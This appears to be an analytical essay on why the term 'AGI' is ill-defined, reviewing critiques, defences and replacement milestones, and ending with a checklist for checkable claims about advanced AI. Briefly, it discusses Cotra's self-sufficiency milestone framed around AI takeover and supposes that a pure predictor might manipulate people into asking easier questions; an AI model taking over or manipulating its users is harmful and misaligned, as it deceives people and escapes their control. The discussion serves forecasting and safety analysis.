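Programmers speak of "technical debt" when they take a shortcut that creates more work later. Similarly, "generality debt" is the habit of calling a system general to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "general", including the variety of tasks a system can do, its ability to cope with unfamiliar data, and results that surprise people. An engineer can test a lift because somebody has specified how much it should carry, but nobody can test a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment" in the same way.

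The last trap is exclusion. Developers promise systems that will serve everyone, but few of the people affected have any say in the design. Image-recognition software from large technology companies labeled Black people as gorillas, and the paper says the problem persisted more than eight years after it became known. Experts in other subjects have little say either. Journalists repeat claims that AI can replace these experts without asking the experts themselves, and most universities can't afford the computing power to pursue a different goal on the same scale.

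The paper is more convincing about the problems than about their cause. Benchmark chasing and mislabelled photographs both occur in narrow AI, and would continue even if everyone stopped saying "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that talk of AGI makes these problems worse. That is plausible, but they don't compare research that invokes AGI with similar research that doesn't to test this.

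They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many routes, and let more people help choose them, including users and those who label training data. In response to the argument that a better definition of AGI would be enough, they grant that DeepMind's levels of AGI avoid some of the traps. But they think people embrace AGI out of a desire for one grand vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word would keep its utopian and apocalyptic associations however carefully someone defined it.

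If the field must have a single goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is vaguer than AGI, and every AI company already claims to be doing it. They answer that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. That is true of a particular product, such as a program that warns nurses about sepsis, but the check is possible because the nurses have a specific goal.

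### How an undefined promise attracts money

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the lack of a definition helps the companies. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product comes out and people see what it does. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can show that the promise has failed. He lists nine uncertainties that sustain it. Four are about what AGI means, what it will do, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

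Investors can't check a promise to build AGI, so they rely on stories about it, such as that AGI will end scarcity. Different investors can believe different stories and still fund the same company. If AGI doesn't come when expected, the company can name a later date or describe a different AGI. A company developing a new type of insulin doesn't have this freedom, because investors can check whether the drug controls blood sugar. Meanwhile, the money invested in AGI pays for enormous data centres, which make the promise look more credible to the next investor.

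His main evidence is investment. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up. These deals show that investors don't insist on a definition, but not that the vagueness attracted them, since they could also see how many people were using ChatGPT. A better test would be to give investors identical accounts of a company and its products, tell half of them that it was pursuing AGI and the other half that it was building office software, and compare how much they offered.

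The evidence of political influence has the same limits. Sam Altman testified before the US Senate in 2023, and President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. Governments listen to people who promise AGI, but they also listen to the heads of other large companies.

Belsunces Gonçalves goes further by making claims about motive. He writes that the ambiguity "is no accident", and that AGI's promoters are advancing a programme that combines hostility to democratic regulation with an ethics centred on the far future. He relies on public statements and documents, which can show what people said and who gained, but rarely why they said it. He also groups together people who want opposite things, such as Ben Goertzel, who opposes regulating AGI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for shutting down its development.

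The paper also misdates the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, which came out in March 2023, by placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony that May. It first describes AGI's feasibility as disputed, but later calls AGI a fiction because it "is not technically feasible".

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the related claim that enthusiasts and people who warn of extinction both help sustain the idea of an all-powerful AI. They may, but a warning that makes a company sound important can still be right. It is safer to say that companies benefit from a vague goal than that they keep it vague on purpose.

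### Helen Toner's fuzzy cloud

Toner is less critical of the term "AGI", which she thinks used to be useful but no longer is. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud because it covers a range of related meanings. Love, life and justice are fuzzy too, but people can still discuss them well, because a fuzzy word works as long as it gives the listener roughly the right idea.

When AGI's promoters adopted the term in the early 2000s, AI systems filtered spam or detected credit card fraud. Every meaning of AGI was a long way off in the same direction, so it hardly mattered which one a speaker had in mind. But AI has progressed unevenly, and today's best systems meet some people's definitions while falling well short of others'. When a speaker mentions "AGI" now, some listeners think of something that already exists and others think of something still far off.

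Her evidence is that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. Many had expected to recognise AGI when they saw it, but this hasn't worked. She imagines a conversation in which one person uses "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including being conscious. She thinks the term is worse than having no word at all, because it lets these people believe they are discussing the same thing.

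Toner would have retired the term "AGI" as early as November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way earlier AI wasn't. People instead coined the term "general-purpose AI", which she says, ironically, is supposed to be totally different from artificial general intelligence.

She finds that people use "AGI" for two purposes. Some want to say that everything will change once AI reaches a certain point, and she advises them to name the point and explain why it matters. Others want to say that AI still has a long way to go, and they can say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". If they want one word, she suggests "superintelligence", which is also fuzzy but far enough beyond present systems to serve as a direction.

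The last suggestion has not held up well. A reader of her essay was already seeing misleading definitions of superintelligence. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a post that otherwise supports her, expresses doubt that superintelligence is far off in every field. By the end of the year, Trump had ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" for ordinary AI, and Elon Musk had announced that superintelligence was here. Her own argument explains why this happened, since people can make a word for something distant lose that meaning by applying it to something closer. The same argument implies that no single word is likely to stay useful for long.

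### The case for keeping the word

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the destination of a drive from New York to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The driver doesn't need to settle exactly where the Bay Area begins before leaving. The roads to Oakland and San Jose are the same for most of the trip, so waiting for an exact address would only waste time.

Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, complains in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that such a poorly defined goal has no roadmap, and that nobody could reliably identify AGI if they reached it. He was right about the second point, but developers have made a lot of progress without agreeing on a definition, largely by training bigger models on more data.

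Toner could accept all of this, because the driving comparison differs from her cloud comparison only about the end of the journey. A driver who says "we're in the Bay Area" at its northern edge is right, but that doesn't help a passenger who has to be in San Jose. The comparison also fails when an AI system's abilities are uneven. A car is in one place at a time, but an AI system can have reached the destination in mathematics while still being far from it in long-term memory.

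Defenders of the word also say that it distinguishes companies by their aims. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek want to build a system that can do almost any mental work, while a firm that makes software for reading X-rays does not. Knowing this helps people decide where to work or which firms to regulate. But "wants to automate most mental work" would convey the same thing without suggesting that OpenAI and DeepSeek agree about what would count as success.

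A stronger defence of "AGI" is that giving up the word because some people stretch its meaning lets those people control the vocabulary. They will stretch the next word too, as what happened to "superintelligence" suggests. People who say "AGI" can also discuss specific abilities. But being specific doesn't always prevent confusion. On Cotra's panel, the moderator had given the panellists a definition, and some of them still answered a different question.

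Finally, a field can pursue what it can't yet define. Biologists study life without agreeing on what it is. People built thermometers long before physicists had a satisfactory theory of temperature, and better thermometers helped physicists develop one. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) uses AGI in a similar way, as a reference point for the breadth of ability the field has always wanted, though it recommends building groups of specialist models instead. The paper is also an example of the illusion of consensus, because it reports a consensus that AGI has not been achieved while admitting that there is little agreement on a definition. In the same year, four academics argued in *Nature* that AGI had been achieved.

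AI developers can't check their measures of AGI against each other the way thermometer makers could by putting two instruments in the same water, and AI companies' share prices can depend on the result. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) responds to the complaint that the dispute over AGI is "merely one of semantics" by arguing that words matter a great deal when they name the end goal of an entire field. It says a good goal must be possible in theory, lead to clear subgoals and come with a way to measure progress. AGI can inspire research without meeting those conditions, but a company can't prove it has reached AGI unless they are met.

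### What the replacements let people check

A replacement goal might have the same problem as AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see that the bomb had worked, and it changed world politics immediately. They expect neither from AGI. Firms take decades to reorganise their work around a new technology, as they did with electricity, so on this view no level of ability, whatever it is called, brings sudden change. But they acknowledge that they could be wrong about AI that improves itself, and they want early warning of it, which definitions of AGI don't provide.

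**Automated AI research.** The first alternative on Toner's list is AI that does all the work of developing better AI. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes that AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She admits that 25% is arbitrary and describes three other milestones. The table shows them for an imaginary company that makes 100 units of progress a month with both people and AI.

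| Point reached | What it means | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI can make at least some progress alone | 5 | 70 |
| Parity | Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | 50 | 40 |
| The 25% test | Losing the people would cost less than a quarter of progress | 80 | 15 |
| Supremacy | People only get in the way, as they now do in computer chess | 105 | 10 |

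The two losses don't have to add up to 100, because people and AI can make each other more productive. In farming, for example, harvests would collapse without tractors, but tractors would produce nothing without people, so farming hasn't reached even adequacy. Cotra thinks AI research probably hasn't either. She warns that a different definition can easily double or triple the expected wait for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

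The test is clear, but no company will dismiss all its staff to run it. An AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, since nobody would hand research over to an AI that could barely do it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, says that outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose. Participants with strong views expected either rapid automation or an early plateau. The report warns that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how research works. For instance, if AI wrote nearly all of a company's code, one group could conclude that research was almost automated, and the other that coding was never the hard part.

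Individual researchers can be more definite. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewees most often cited coding ability as evidence that would change their minds. One wanted to see an AI write 10,000 lines of code without an error.

**Human-like adaptability.** Toner's next suggestion is AI that adapts as well as people do. Such AI could put workers out of a job permanently, because it could learn any new job as quickly as they could. Outsiders could test this more easily. An employer might give an AI system and a group of new recruits the same unfamiliar job and training, then compare them after three months. One trial wouldn't be enough, because the result would depend on the job and the recruits, but the public could see if the AI failed.

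*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a milestone at which AI systems and machinery could keep making more copies of themselves if every human died. Robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them, and build and repair the power stations. The robots and factories have to exist for the milestone to be met, even if AI is already able to do all this. Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

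In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, this definition helps Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee quickly find a real disagreement and the reason for it. Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. As Cotra recalls, Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But he doubts the robots, which lack good hands and may break down within days of use. He also thinks chip factories depend on knowledge that workers have never written down. Cotra answers that AI could learn it by training on the same jobs and by trial and error.

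They can therefore watch robot hands, repair costs and automated factories for signs of who is right. Most people arguing about AGI have no comparable way to check. But self-sufficiency would come far too late to serve as a warning. Cotra says people shouldn't wait for it before putting safeguards in place, and suggests forecasting weaker versions, such as an AI population that needs only a thousand human helpers.

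Toner's final suggestion is AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. Such AI would matter enormously, but there is no accepted test for it.

**Transformative AI** usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the term focuses on measurable effects instead of abilities. Economists could look for those effects in wages and output, but only after they occur. Even then they might miss them, just as someone expecting dramatic growth might have missed the industrial revolution, when growth averaged less than 3% a year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that effects depend on the world as well as on the system. An AI can't do all of a medical researcher's job if the law forbids it to run experiments on patients, however capable it is.

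Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which covers a long list of abilities. Some are easy to check, such as proving an unsolved theorem, but whether an AI can write an "extremely good" novel is a matter of taste. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the list also includes things people would have to allow an AI to do, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. They call the abilities "capability" and the things people must allow "power". It isn't obvious whether Amodei's term would apply to a system that had all of the abilities but none of the permissions.

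Some AI companies publish safety policies that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for autonomous AI research. In the 2025 version, one test was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. This test is much more precise than "AGI" because it specifies the job, the level of experience and the employer. The company also knows which safeguards to apply when a model meets the threshold, and a model can meet it while failing at many unrelated tasks.

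But the company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and can revise both. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that a criterion is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict, like a safety rule written by the firm it regulates, though this doesn't make the criterion false. He asks who wrote each definition, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it.

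| Replacement | What would settle it | Who could get the evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | How fast research continues without people | Mainly the company | Possibly only after the fact |
| Human-like adaptability | Comparisons with new employees in unfamiliar jobs | Any employer with access to the system | As soon as a system is ready to test |
| Self-sufficient AI | Mines, factories and power stations that run without people | Anyone who can inspect them | Very late |
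| Transformative AI | Large changes in work and the economy | Economists and historians | Years afterwards |
| Powerful AI | A separate test for each ability on the list | Outside experts, for most items | Gradually |
| Safety-framework threshold | The company's own test for one dangerous ability | The company, and outsiders it admits | Before release, if the company tests in time |

None of the six alternatives covers everything people mean by AGI. That may be an advantage, since a forecaster, an employer and a safety inspector need to know different things.

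### How to state a claim about advanced AI

Someone who wants to make a claim that others can check should specify seven things, whichever word they use for the technology.

1. **The task.** *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* recommends real tasks with real economic consequences, because a system can solve an artificial one by a method that is no use elsewhere.
2. **The comparator.** The claim should name the people the system has to match, and they need a fair chance, with the same tools and enough time.
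3. **The reliability.** The claim should give a rate of serious errors, not just an average score.
4. **The cost.** OpenAI's o3 solved ARC puzzles for about $30 each in one mode and about $3,000 in another, Science News reports. Both modes produced solutions, but few employers would consider them equivalent.
5. **The autonomy.** *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a highly capable system might only answer questions and never act. The claim should say how much a person has to do. It shouldn't assume that a system that only answers questions is safe, because one built purely to predict well would have a reason to manipulate people into asking easier questions.
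6. **The evidence.** This means the test itself, who has seen the questions and whether the results will come out if they are bad.
7. **The judge.** Somebody other than the person making the claim should decide whether it has come true.

Take the sentence "AI will soon be as good as a lawyer." A speaker might turn it into something like this:

By the end of 2028, an AI system will draft employment contracts for small businesses in England at least as well as solicitors with five years' experience in that field. It will draft 600 contracts from real clients' written instructions, all given after the developer has stopped changing the system, and none will contain a serious legal error. Nobody will help the system between the instructions and the finished draft, and each contract will cost less than £40, including any checking by a person. Three senior employment solicitors, chosen by their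 professional body, will mark the drafts without knowing which ones came from the AI, and the testers will publish all the results.

The number 600 isn't arbitrary. If the system really made a serious error in one contract out of every 200, its chance of getting through 600 without one would be

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{600} \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. A perfect run would therefore be good evidence that the true error rate was lower than that. A perfect run of 20 contracts would prove very little, because a system with the same fault would manage it about nine times out of ten.

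The new version is long and rather dull, and it covers only a small part of what lawyers do. Someone making a claim about the whole profession would need similar claims for arguing in court, negotiating a settlement and calming a frightened client, and might well expect a different date for each.
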